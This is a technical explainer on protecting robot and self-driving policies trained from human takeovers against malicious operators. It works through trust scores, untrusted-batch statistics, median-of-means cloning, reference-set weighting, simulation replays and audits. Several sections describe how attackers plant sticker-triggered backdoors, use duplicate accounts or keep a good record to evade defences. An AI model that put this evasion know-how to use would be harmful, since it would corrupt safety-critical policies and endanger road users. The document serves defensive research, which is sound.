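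A learning method doesn't need a fixed majority rule if the task supplies its own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), simulated trainers told a program whether its moves in a small version of Pac-Man were right or wrong. The program also learned from the game's score, and it estimated each trainer's reliability partly by comparing the feedback with what it had learned from the score. Eight trainers were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and commented on about a fifth of the moves. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the program learned faster than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time.

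A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the program could learn to reverse the first trainer's answers. Yamagata and colleagues point out that a trainer who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, once the program has learned that the answers are wrong.

This trick would only partly transfer to takeovers, because a steering correction has no single opposite the way a "wrong" label does. If a company knows that an operator's 30-degree turn was harmful, it still doesn't know whether the car should have turned by 10 degrees or gone straight. At most, it could conclude that the policy's own action was better, and only if the operator is so consistently harmful that every takeover can be reversed.

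Operators may not be that consistent. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' tests, the adversarial expert answered honestly at random, either half or three-quarters of the time. The method still found the correct reward in every run, but gave that expert a trust value near or slightly above zero instead of a negative one. Yamagata and colleagues average each trainer's reliability over all situations, and leave detecting trainers who become unreliable only in some situations to later work. A driver who behaves well until a certain sticker comes into view would be such a case.

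Trust scores also need enough evidence about each person. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, make this explicit. Their trust score for a trainer is

(agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2),

where each agreement or disagreement with the group's combined verdict counts for more if that verdict is clear. A new trainer starts at 0.5, and one with six full agreements and two disagreements has 0.7. They assume that more than half of the trainers do better than guessing, and describe the underlying trust model as able to identify malicious users. Their experiments varied only how often simulated trainers were right. When all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, simple voting did slightly better than the trust scores.

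Robot projects often have little evidence per operator. In *I3L*, each of the three operators recorded 75 episodes over three rounds. If a reviewer judged each episode as good or bad, and the true rate of good ones was 80%, the estimated rate could easily fall between 71% and 89%. Customers who drive their own cars may contribute far less evidence. A driver whose takeovers are right 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting five out of five right, so in a fleet of half a million such drivers, about 25,000 would have a perfect record after five takeovers.

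## When does weighting by trust or consistency limit the damage, and when does it fail?

Weighting works best against an operator who simply takes over more often than everyone else. Suppose ten honest operators each take over twice for a fallen cyclist and brake at 3 m/s², while one malicious operator takes over 20 times without braking. Half of the 40 corrections are malicious, so a policy that learns the plain average brakes at 1.5 m/s². If every operator has the same total weight instead, the malicious one has one vote in 11, and the policy brakes at

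(10 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 11 ≈ 2.7 m/s².

A policy that follows the median operator, the sixth of the 11 in order of braking, brakes at 3 m/s². If the car is traveling at 15 m/s and the cyclist is 40 meters ahead, the car hits the cyclist at 37 km/h under the plain average and at 9 km/h under the equal vote. Under the median, it stops 2.5 meters short of the cyclist.

Both rules require a record of who made each correction, but not an estimate of anyone's skill. The equal vote divides each correction's weight by the number of corrections from that operator, so an attacker gains nothing by taking over more often. The median is a simple form of weighting by consistency, because an operator far from the others can't pull it any further than one slightly below the middle. Equal votes waste some honest data. If all 11 operators were honest, the 40 corrections would be only as informative as about 24,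 because each of the busiest operator's corrections would count for so little.

The attacker can get around both rules by using more accounts. If the same 20 corrections come from 11 accounts, the 11 malicious votes outnumber the ten honest ones. The median falls to 0 and the equal vote to 1.4 m/s², slightly worse than the plain average. With nine accounts, the median would still be 3 m/s². Real operators don't all brake equally hard, so the median would fall more gradually. If the honest rates were spread evenly from 2.1 to 3.9 m/s², nine malicious accounts would lower the median to 2.1 m/s², the rate of the gentlest honest operator.

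Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that a system taking advice from people must model how credible they are, because an adversary may give it wrong advice. How well it can do this depends largely on how much data each person supplies.

### Many corrections from each operator

Statisticians call this problem learning from untrusted batches, where a batch is all the data from one contributor. Most contributors are honest, but a fraction ε are malicious and can choose their data after seeing everyone else's.

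Suppose honest operators brake at half of all yellow lights, and 10% of operators are malicious and want the policy to brake more often. If each operator contributes one yellow light, the malicious ones can all brake and raise the overall share from 50% to 55%. Nobody can pick them out, because half of the honest operators braked too. If each operator contributes 100 yellow lights, an honest one will usually have braked at between 40 and 60 of them, so someone who braked at all 100 stands out. To blend in, malicious operators can brake at no more than about 60, which raises the overall share only to 51%. With 10,000 lights each, they could raise it only to about 50.1%.

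Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved a general version of this result for choices among a fixed set of options. Their motivating example was autocorrect software that learns from millions of phone users, some of whom want to embarrass the company. If each contributor supplies n samples, and the behavior of every honest contributor is within a distance η of the behavior to be learned, the error can be as low as a constant times

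η + ε/√n.

Here the error is the sum of the differences in probability over all the options. Even if honest contributors all behave identically, no method can reliably get the error below ε/√(2n), no matter how many contributors there are. Qiao and Valiant proved the favorable half of the result only for malicious shares below 1 in 900. The number of contributors their method needs also grows with 1/ε², which is a million for a malicious share of 1 in 1,000.

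Their main method also takes exponentially longer as the number of options grows. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) describes faster methods whose error is larger only by a factor of about √log(1/ε). These methods use a form of trust weighting called filtering. They start with equal weights, look for the largest skew that the contributors together produce in the data, reduce the weights of the contributors most responsible for it, and repeat until little skew remains.

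More data per person doesn't remove the term η. If every honest operator brakes five percentage points less often than the company wants, the policy will too. Differences among honest operators also make attackers harder to detect. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) studied how well the average across all contributors can be estimated when honest ones typically differ from it by h. They proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √ε·h + ε/√n, plus a term for ordinary sampling error.

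Suppose 1% of operators are malicious and each operator supplies 100 corrections. Honest operators' usual braking rates differ by about 0.5 m/s², and each person's braking varies by the same amount from one occasion to the next. Leaving out constants, the term for differences between honest operators is √0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 m/s², and the term for each person's random variation is 0.01 × 0.5/√100 = 0.0005 m/s². The attackers can therefore do about 100 times as much damage by hiding among the differences between honest operators as by exploiting random variation.

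Results about averages may not carry over to policies. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant to policies because it covers learned predictors of almost any kind. It proves that a method can't be robust if it merges everyone's data before training. If 10% of contributors are malicious, an attack can leave any such method with an error above 1.4% at least one time in 20, however much data it has. Ordinary behavior cloning merges data this way, and a company that doesn't record who contributed each clip has no alternative.

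If the method keeps track of who supplied what, the error can shrink to the order of

1/√(kn) + ε/√n,

where k is the number of honest contributors. Suppose there are 100 contributors, ten of them malicious, and each supplies 1,000 samples. Without constants, the formula gives about 0.65%, compared with 3.2% for training on a single honest contributor's data. Pooling data is therefore worthwhile even when some contributors are malicious. With ten samples each, the figure rises to 6.5%, and adding contributors can't reduce it to zero. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that the number of samples from each one has to grow.

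### Why rare situations lose this benefit

In the fallen-cyclist example, n is only 2 for each honest operator who took part and 0 for the rest of the fleet, so dividing ε by √2 helps little. The relevant ε is also larger than the malicious share of the whole fleet, because it counts only operators who have taken over in this situation. One malicious operator among 10,000 is 0.01% of the fleet but 9% of the 11 people who have ever taken over near a fallen cyclist.

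A company could apply the theory to its whole dataset, where n is large, but an overall guarantee permits large errors in rare situations. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 samples, 40 of them with fallen cyclists, and a method guarantees a total error of at most 0.1%. A policy that never brakes for fallen cyclists but is otherwise perfect has an error of 0.08%, because it moves 0.04% of the probability from braking to not braking and the error counts both the decrease and the increase.

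Combining rare situations into broader categories would raise n. For example, if fallen cyclists, fallen motorcyclists and pedestrians lying in the road all counted as one kind of situation, each operator would have more relevant corrections. But honest operators would differ more within the broader category, which would increase η and h. The company would accept more error from honest differences to reduce the error from malicious operators.

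### An insider with a 98% record

Consider an operator who makes 980 good corrections in all kinds of situations and 20 bad ones, all involving fallen cyclists. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a reputation scheme for people who collect data with their phones, estimates a worker's reputation as

successes / (successes + failures).

The insider's reputation is 980/1,000, or 98%. If operators were weighted by reputation and the ten honest ones had perfect records, the policy would brake at 1.52 m/s² instead of 1.5. If the honest operators had made ordinary mistakes and had records of 95%, the insider would count for more than each of them and the policy would brake at 1.48 m/s², so trust weighting would do slight harm. Both figures assume that somebody recognized the insider's 20 bad corrections as failures; otherwise the insider's record would be perfect.

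*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) points out that a worker's overall reputation reflects only their skill at earlier tasks. A separate score for each kind of situation would expose this insider. For fallen cyclists, the formula from *MTIRL* gives the insider a trust score of (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 5%, and each honest operator (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. With these weights, the policy brakes at 2.83 m/s², and the car stops about 20 centimeters short of the cyclist. However, the group's verdict must come from counting operators, who favor braking ten to one, because counting corrections would give a tie at 20 each.

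Scoring each situation separately also requires the right categories, and a company is unlikely to have a category for cars with a certain sticker. If all 1,000 of the insider's corrections come from following other vehicles, and 20 of them are needless braking behind cars with the sticker, the insider's score for following vehicles is again 98%.

ILEED and LEOS-IL don't need categories chosen in advance. Pan and colleagues' LEOS-IL also scores each action separately, so a bad action by a skilled person can in principle get a low score. But it judges actions partly by who takes them, so if only the most highly rated operator ever brakes behind the sticker, LEOS-IL would tend to classify that braking as expert behavior.

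Tian and colleagues show that plentiful data may not fix the weakness of overall scores. They analyzed methods that give each contributor a single score, drop contributors with poor scores and average the rest. In the worst case, the error that malicious contributors cause is √d times the smallest achievable, where d is the number of quantities to estimate.

Suppose a company compares operators' braking in 100 kinds of situation, using 100 corrections from each operator in every kind. If single corrections typically vary by one unit, an honest operator's average is typically off by 0.1 in each kind. Across all 100 kinds, that puts the operator at a distance of √100 × 0.1 = 1 from the correct averages. A malicious operator who is off by a full unit in one kind and exactly right in the others is at the same distance. If 10% of operators do this in the same kind of situation, they shift the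 overall average for that kind by 0.1 units, ten times the 0.01 that ε/√n gives for ε = 0.1 and n = 100. Filtering can catch them because operators disagree about that kind of situation far more than random variation would explain.

Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026) consider a still harder case in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, where a share ε of contributors is entirely malicious and a share α of every other contributor's samples is also corrupt. The best achievable error is of the order of √α, and collecting more samples from each contributor doesn't reduce it. Their proof requires ε + 5α to be below 1/18, so it would not cover a fleet in which 2% of everyone's corrections were bad.

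### Scores that react too slowly

An operator may also make good corrections for a long time and then start making bad ones. After 980 good corrections, the insider would have to make 109 bad ones in a row before their reputation fell below 90%. A score can react faster if it gives more weight to recent behavior. For example, each new score could be 90% of the old one, plus 10 percentage points if the latest correction was good. Seven bad corrections in a row would then reduce a perfect score to below 50%.

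But a score that falls quickly also recovers quickly. If the insider makes 49 good corrections after each bad one, the score drops from nearly 100% to about 90% and is back above 99.9% before the next bad correction. The score would also be less stable for honest operators. Someone who is right 80% of the time would often score anywhere from 71% to 89%.

Lowering the weight of an operator's data doesn't change a policy that has already learned from it. The company has to retrain the policy, and it needs the old recordings with the operator's identity attached so it knows which ones to discount.

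### Collusion and duplicate accounts

*Social Turing Tests* (2012), which tested whether people can recognize fake social media profiles, notes that majority votes are very accurate as long as the voters' errors are uncorrelated. For example, if 11 operators are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right almost 99% of the time if they err independently, but only 80% of the time if they all err on the same occasions. Colluding operators can agree in advance on the same wrong answer.

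One person can also imitate a colluding group by creating many identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) notes that an attacker with one more identity than there are honest voters can outvote them, as the 11 accounts did in the braking example. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) lists vehicle networks and robot systems among the possible targets, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) examines attackers who use duplicate identities to strengthen targeted poisoning.

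Extra identities are much easier to get in some systems than in others. A customer needs a car for each one, although several owners could work together, while a contributor to an open robot dataset may need only another account. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) considers attackers who buy fake accounts on an underground market or alter the data that existing accounts send.

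Low starting weights can limit the influence of new accounts. Suppose ten established operators with full weight brake at 3 m/s² for the fallen cyclist, and nine new accounts don't brake. If all accounts have equal weight, the policy brakes at 1.6 m/s². If new accounts start with half weight, it brakes at 2.1 m/s², and with a tenth, at about 2.8 m/s². With a starting weight of zero, the attack has no effect, but honest newcomers have no influence either. An attacker who can wait could also use each account honestly until it has full weight, and the policy would brake at 1.6 m/s² again.

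*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) simulated a similar strategy in an online market. Colluding witnesses reported accurately on most sellers and falsely praised only their partners. The accurate reports gave them the credibility to mislead customers. The worst-affected group of customers had a loss of about 0.4 on the study's scale when witnesses lied at random and around 0.9 when they colluded.

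Weighting votes by trust can make the result less reliable. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated data labeling by 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Weighted majority voting was the worst of five methods, and it did worse than a plain majority vote when saboteurs made up about 30% of the workers. One possible reason is that saboteurs who win some votes gain weight in later ones. Two methods that calculated the probability of each answer stayed accurate until about 35% of workers were saboteurs, though their results became more erratic as the number of saboteurs grew.

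A method that handles careless workers well may still fail against a coordinated attack. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), methods that estimate worker ability, including Dawid and Skene's, held up well against workers who answered at random. The study treats colluding workers, who all give the same answer, as more malicious and tests them separately. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) leaves to future work both more advanced adversaries and data that arrive continuously, as corrections from a fleet of cars or robots do.

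A company could also require more than a simple majority before it changes the policy's behavior. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that keep the status quo unless a large enough majority wants to change it. Honest voters can still bring about change under these rules when up to one-third of the voters are fake. Suppose a change needs two-thirds of the accounts, and ten honest operators agree with one another. An attacker would need 20 accounts to impose a change, compared with 11 under simple majority voting. But six accounts could block a correction that all ten honest operators wanted, so the rule is much more useful for protecting good behavior than for correcting a policy that already behaves badly.

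Evidence from outside the reported data can help even when most identities are malicious. In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues, 2022), robots reported traffic on a model road network during a Sybil attack. The system checked their radio signals for signs that several identities shared one transmitter. This check identified honest robots as honest about 83.5% of the time, and malicious ones as honest about 17% of the time. With malicious robots in the majority, two methods that used the check misjudged the traffic 30.5% and 29% of the time. That is far too often for a safety decision, but a majority vote would have favored the attackers. For cars, the equivalent might be a verified driver's license or evidence that several accounts use the same vehicle, though neither would expose 11 real accomplices each using their own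 car.

### The honest operator who disagrees

A rule that protects against a malicious minority also suppresses an honest one. Suppose ten operators pass a junction where black ice forms in the shade. Nine coast because they don't know about the ice. The tenth lives nearby and brakes early at 3 m/s². The median response is to coast, and an equally weighted average produces only 0.3 m/s² of braking. A consistency score would also reduce the tenth operator's weight, so their next correction would count for even less. A company that looks only at how often operators agree can't distinguish this operator from an attacker who brakes for no reason.

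The method that Konstantinov and colleagues use in their proof can exclude a whole group of honest contributors. For each pair of contributors, it finds the predictor whose average error differs most between their datasets. It marks a contributor as trusted only if this difference is small for at least half of the other contributors, and it trains only on trusted data. The proof assumes that all honest contributors face the same mix of situations, but real operators don't. If only five of 100 operators drive on snowy mountain roads, each one's data may resemble only that of the other four, and the method could discard the data from all five, including every recording of snow.

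A trusted dataset doesn't necessarily prevent this. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each contributor i with a small clean reference set, and choose the weights w_i that minimize

Σ w_i d_i + λ √(Σ w_i² / m_i).

The weights add up to 1, d_i measures how far contributor i's data differ from the reference set, and m_i is the contributor's number of samples. The first term favors contributors who resemble the reference set, and the second favors spreading the weight over more data. Suppose three contributors have 100 samples each, their d_i values are 0, 0.05 and 0.3, and λ is 1. Their weights are then 69%, 31% and 0. The third contributor could be an attacker or, if the reference set comes from sunny roads, the only person who drives in snow. Konstantinov and Lampert describe their method as suppressing "irrelevant or corrupted data", and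 it doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't need an honest majority, because it compares each contributor with the reference set.

Tian and colleagues' own method, which uses filtering, produces a shared estimate and a separate one for each contributor. A contributor's estimate can differ from the shared one if their data differ enough. A car company could do something similar by region, so that mountain drivers mainly influence how cars behave in the mountains. But an attacker would then only need to outnumber the honest operators in that region.

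### When weighting is worth using

Weighting by trust or consistency limits the damage only when several conditions hold in the situation under attack, not just across the fleet. The company has to know who made each correction, and it must be hard for one person to obtain many identities. Honest operators have to outnumber malicious ones in that situation, unless the company has a relevant reference set or outside evidence about identities. Each operator also has to make enough corrections of that kind to reveal a pattern, and honest operators have to agree closely enough that an attacker can't hide among them.

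| Source of corrections | Are duplicate identities difficult to obtain? | How many similar corrections does each person make? | Likely value of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed teleoperators repeating one robot task | Yes | Often many | High for common mistakes, low for a rare trigger |
| Safety drivers and remote operators | Yes | Many in common situations, few in rare ones | Moderate |
| Customers whose clips carry no identity | Irrelevant, because nobody can group the clips | Unknown | None |
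| Contributors to open robot datasets | Often not | Varies | Low without identity checks |

A factory where 20 employees teach a robot to fold shirts comes closest to meeting the conditions. Each might correct the same sleeve fold 100 times, so someone who keeps folding it the wrong way would stand out. But if only one shirt in 1,000 has the trigger pattern, each employee may have corrected the folding of such a shirt once or never. Capping each person's total weight would still stop one employee from dominating those few examples through repeated corrections, but it would do little if no one else had corrected one.

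## What limits the damage without relying on an operator's reputation?

A company can't weight corrections by trust in the operator if the recordings don't identify who made them, and such weights do little in situations that each operator has corrected only once or twice. Other safeguards are based on the correction instead of the person. The company can limit how much a few odd recordings affect training, compare recordings with verified ones, check what a correction led to, or ask other people what they would have done.

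### The median of many groups

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average in behavior cloning with a median of means. In a simplified example, a program has 60 recordings of drivers approaching a red light, in which 54 honest drivers brake at 3 m/s² and six malicious ones don't brake. The plain average is 2.7 m/s². If the program shuffles the recordings into 20 groups of three and averages each group, the malicious recordings can affect at most six groups. At least 14 groups still average exactly 3 m/s², so the median of the group averages is also 3 m/s².

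For a policy, the method compares losses instead of braking rates. Write ℓ_j(π) for the average behavior-cloning loss of policy π in group j. Training looks for the policy π that minimizes

max over π′ of median_j (ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)),

where π′ is a rival policy that learns at the same time. Each training step shuffles the data into new groups, finds the group with the median difference in loss, and adjusts both policies on that group alone. A malicious recording that neither policy fits in the same way tends to push its group away from the median, so that step ignores it.

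If a share ε of the samples is corrupt, each group may contain at most 1/(3ε) samples, so that at least two-thirds of the groups are clean. This works because one corrupt sample can spoil only one group. The limit is 33 samples per group for 1% corruption and three for 10%. A company has to guess ε, and should base its guess on the samples actually drawn in training. In the earlier example of Intervention Weighted Regression, the equal split raised the malicious share from 0.1% to 2.5%, which would reduce the largest safe group from 333 samples to 13.

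Liu and colleagues prove that, even if an adversary chooses which samples to corrupt and how, the squared distance between the learned policy and the honest expert is at most of the order of

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ.

The distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the expert visits. N is the number of samples, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ sets the probability that the guarantee fails. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data. The second term, τ, is the final value of the training objective, part of which grows with ε.

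In tests on four simulated robots, the method learned from 60,000 samples, up to 20% of them corrupt, and performed almost as well as ordinary cloning did on clean data. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupt data. The method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary cloning to reach 95% of the expert's performance. However, the tests covered only corrupt samples scattered at random through the data, with actions set to an extreme or random value.

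A malicious operator would concentrate on one situation, where a guarantee about the average offers little protection. In the earlier example, 25 of 100,000 samples show a fallen cyclist, and five of the 25 are malicious. A policy that never brakes for fallen cyclists but is otherwise perfect has an average squared distance of 0.00025. Leaving out constants, the first term of the guarantee exceeds that once there are more than about 70 billion possible policies, and a neural network can represent far more, so the guarantee can't rule out such a policy.

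Using the median may not exclude the five samples either. They make up 0.005% of the data, so the company could use 15 groups of about 6,667. One failure to brake might change its group's average loss difference by 9/6,667, or 0.00135. If the difference typically varies by 1 between ordinary samples, group averages vary by about 0.012 by chance, nine times as much. The malicious samples would then end up in the median group about as often as the honest ones, and the policy would again learn to brake at roughly 2.4 m/s². The cyclist samples could decide the comparison only if the two policies agreed almost perfectly on ordinary driving. Much smaller groups could make matters worse, because a group with an honest recording of a fallen cyclist would also have an unusual average, and training would skip it.

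Median-of-means cloning limits the damage from wrong corrections in common situations, including corrections from anonymous or duplicate accounts. It doesn't help against a needless takeover followed by perfect driving, because the recorded actions are correct.

### Comparing recordings with verified ones

A clean reference set is a small set of recordings that a company has verified as good. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, by Pandian and Baheri, uses one to weight all the other recordings in three steps:

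1. A classifier learns to distinguish reference trajectories from those in the main dataset. Its output d is high for a trajectory that looks like the reference set.
2. Each trajectory in the main dataset gets the weight w = d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2.
3. Behavior cloning trains on the main dataset with these weights.

A trajectory with d = 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with d = 0.1 gets about 0.11. With a perfect classifier, these weights would make the main dataset equivalent to a clean one. The proof holds for any corrupt share α as long as the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − α), so a maximum of 2 covers contamination of up to 50%. With that maximum, the proof multiplies the classifier's average error by (1 + 2)², or nine.

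*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* reports tests on four simulated robots with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of trajectories corrupt. The reference set contained 20% of the expert trajectories. With up to 60% of trajectories corrupt, the method kept more than 80% of its performance on clean data, while ordinary cloning kept about 52% at 60%. Training took 4% longer. With mild sensor noise in a small share of the data, the method sometimes did 3–7% worse than the best alternative.

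The results at 100% corruption are puzzling. One robot still scored above 10,000 when every training trajectory had corrupted actions, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. With no intact trajectories, the method can only reweight damaged ones, and it doesn't train the policy on the reference set, so something else must explain at least part of this result.

The noise that Pandian and Baheri added to actions also ran through whole trajectories, whereas a malicious driver might brake needlessly for two seconds of a 60-second recording. Most of that recording would be good driving, so a classifier that judges it as a whole could miss the braking. For teleoperation logs that attackers can reach, *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, recommends training that gives poisoned demonstrations less weight, but this could also miss such a short mistake.

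The reference set also has to contain the situation under attack. If it has no fallen cyclists, the classifier can identify recordings from the main dataset by the cyclist alone, whatever the driver did. All 25 recordings might then get the minimum weight of 0.001. Together they would count as much as 0.025 ordinary recordings, and the malicious share would still be 20%. The policy would learn little from the honest drivers and would respond to a fallen cyclist however it had learned to respond to other obstacles.

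With a few verified examples of braking for fallen cyclists, the classifier could give the honest recordings a weight near 1 and the malicious ones 0.001. That would restore braking to almost exactly 3 m/s². A random reference set would probably contain no fallen cyclists, so a company would do better to choose hazards deliberately and stage some on a test track with dummies.

A gap in the reference set can occasionally weaken a backdoor, because recordings that show a sticker absent from every verified recording may get little weight. The same weighting would also suppress honest corrections for a new kind of vehicle or road sign until the company updated the reference set. The people who verify recordings also need supervision, because one malicious verifier could approve bad corrections that then serve as the standard for all the others.

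### Letting an estimate overrule the human

A value function can judge a correction by whether it made success more likely, instead of labeling every correction positive as RECAP does. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, test a version of this on a two-armed robot. By default, human corrections get the same weight as demonstrations. In an optional later stage, each moment of a correction gets the weight

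g = 1 + tanh((1 − p)·A_v + p·A_e).

Here p is the estimated probability that the task will succeed. A_v is the change in the log odds of success over one step, and A_e measures whether the task moved toward completion faster or slower than expected. The formula therefore emphasizes success while success is in doubt, and speed once success is likely. Because tanh is always between −1 and 1, g is always between 0 and 2.

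If p is 50%, a correction that raises it to 73% and makes two steps of progress in one step gets a weight of about 1.76. One that lowers it to 27% and makes no progress gets 0.24.

The network that estimates p trains only on runs the robot completed alone and on what the robot did after the last takeover in other runs. An operator therefore can't make it rate a bad maneuver as good just by finishing the task afterward. The network that estimates speed does train on successful corrections, so it is more exposed to poisoned data.

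On three tasks, the full method raised success from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88%, and from 12% to 38%. These gains also reflect several rounds of extra practice, so they don't isolate the effect of reweighting corrections. Corrections had average weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95 on the three tasks, which Fang and colleagues consider consistent with operators usually being helpful. They tested no malicious operators, so it is unknown how low the weights of deliberately bad corrections would fall.

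The same formula could help or harm a car that meets a fallen cyclist, depending on its estimates. If they reflect the danger, the 20 honest corrections might get a weight of 1.76 and the five malicious ones 0.24. The policy would then learn to brake at 2.90 m/s² instead of the 2.4 it would learn without the weights. But if the networks were trained on almost no fallen cyclists, they might estimate a 95% chance of a successful trip whether the car brakes or drives on. Braking would then count as lost progress and get a weight of 0.26, while driving on would get 1. The policy would learn to brake at only 1.53 m/s², so the check would do more harm than the attack did by itself.

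This kind of mistake is most likely where corrections matter most, because the value function learns from much the same data as the policy. Even in familiar tasks, a strict filter would have rejected many of the honest corrections in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study. A company could keep more of these corrections by sending disputed ones to human reviewers instead of rejecting them automatically.

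### Replaying the scene

A simulator can test whether a takeover was necessary. In a safety study, Waymo simulated what would have happened if its trained operators had not taken over. The study lists 47 contacts with other road users or objects, of which 18 happened and 29 occurred only in simulation. Waymo did this to measure safety, but a company could use the same technique to select training data.

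The simulator would run the scene twice from the moment of the takeover, once with the driver's recorded actions and once with the policy in control. If the policy brakes for the cyclist as well as the driver does, training should not penalize its braking. This would defeat a needless takeover aimed at a method such as RLIF. If the policy stops safely and the driver doesn't, training should not copy the driver. For a late takeover, the simulator can start earlier and find when the car should have begun to brake.

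However, a replay without a collision doesn't prove the driver was wrong. Many honest drivers take over as a precaution, and the simulator may not include what they noticed. In the earlier black ice example, a simulator with dry asphalt would show the car coasting safely through the junction. A strict veto would then delete the local driver's early braking, which was the only good correction. Replays are also less reliable when other people would have reacted differently, as a pedestrian might if the car had kept moving.

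### Rules about distance and braking

A fixed safety rule doesn't depend on learned estimates. Sun, Yang and Mangharam (2023), in *MEGA-DAgger*, use one to filter takeovers in a simulated car race. They define h as the squared distance to the nearest obstacle minus the square of a minimum safe distance, and require at each step that

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. The closer the car is to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. If γ is 0.2 and the minimum distance is 0.42 meters, a car one meter from a wall may be 0.95 meters away at the next step, but not 0.90. When a human or software expert breaks the rule, the filter ends the recording and deletes the preceding 70 steps as well.

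The experts in the experiment were programs that steered the wrong way with a set probability between 10% and 100%. HG-DAgger did considerably better with the filter than when Sun and colleagues deleted the same amount of data at random, so the gain came from which data the filter removed.

Such a rule should catch a driver who fails to brake for a cyclist, but not one who brakes on an empty road, because needless braking keeps the car farther from everything. It could also delete an honest emergency stop. A driver who takes over late may still be approaching the obstacle too fast for several steps, even while braking as hard as possible.

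*MEGA-DAgger* also resolves disagreements between experts. When several experts have acted in nearly identical situations, the action with the highest combined score for safety and speed replaces the others. The number of accounts therefore doesn't matter, and one good correction can replace 20 bad ones. But a bad correction would replace every honest one if it scored highest. If the scores are scaled within the group and the experts respond to a fallen cyclist in only two ways, braking gets 1 for safety and 0 for speed, not braking gets 0 and 1, and the two actions tie.

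Established traffic formulas can provide a second standard for judging corrections. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) combines human feedback with physics-based traffic models to reduce the harm from imperfect feedback. For a car at speed v and distance d from an obstacle, the braking rate needed to stop in time is v²/(2d). At 15 m/s and 40 meters, this is 2.8 m/s², so a correction that brakes at 3 m/s² passes and one without braking fails. A company could also flag hard braking on a road that appears empty, where the needed rate is zero. This would catch some needless braking, but it would also flag honest braking for hazards that the sensors missed.

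### Second opinions

Human reviewers can recognize hazards that a formula or simulator leaves out. To keep their judgment independent, they should watch the recording up to the takeover and choose a response before they see what the operator did. The company should assign recordings to reviewers at random so that an attacker can't send them to an accomplice. Asking reviewers to choose between braking, steering and leaving the car alone is probably more reliable than asking for exact steering angles, because people's after-the-fact labels were often inconsistent in Laskey and colleagues' robot study.

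If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If 1% of reviewers are malicious, a random panel of three will have a malicious majority in about one case in 3,400.

The main drawback is the labor required. If each reviewer needs two minutes per clip, getting three opinions on a random 10% of 11,162 takeovers, the size of the dataset Ren and colleagues used, would take about 112 hours. For a fleet that uploads half a million takeovers a week, the same audit would take 5,000 hours a week, or 125 full-time reviewers.

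If a company reviews a random share r of its takeovers, and k of them are bad, the chance that the audit includes at least one bad takeover is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

| Share reviewed | At least one of 3 bad takeovers | At least one of 20 bad takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% |
| 25% | 58% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every bad takeover they see. If they recognize 80%, a 10% audit has about an 81% chance of catching at least one of 20 bad takeovers, and about a 22% chance of catching at least one of three.

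Finding one bad takeover is also much easier than removing them all. On average, a 10% audit reviews two of the 20 bad takeovers and leaves 18 in the training data. If the company knows who made a bad correction, it can review that person's other takeovers, even if it never calculates a reputation. If the clips are anonymous, reviewers could search for recordings of similar situations instead.

Concentrating reviews on rare situations takes much less reviewer time than auditing a larger random share of takeovers. Getting three opinions on all 25 fallen-cyclist takeovers would take two and a half hours and cover all five malicious ones, whereas a random 10% audit would more likely than not miss all five. The company first has to recognize which situations are rare, for example by counting how many similar recordings each takeover has. It also needs enough reviewers. If a fifth of the 11,162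 takeovers came from rare situations, getting three opinions on each would take about 223 hours.

### Reviewing the most influential corrections first

Reviewers could also begin with the recordings that change the policy most. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's success without retraining the policy for each one. They run the trained policy many times and give each run a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then calculate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of the actions in those runs. A demonstration's influence is roughly the average of

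R × (its total effect on the actions in the run).

If a demonstration made the actions in failed runs more likely, its influence is negative, and reviewers should look at it early.

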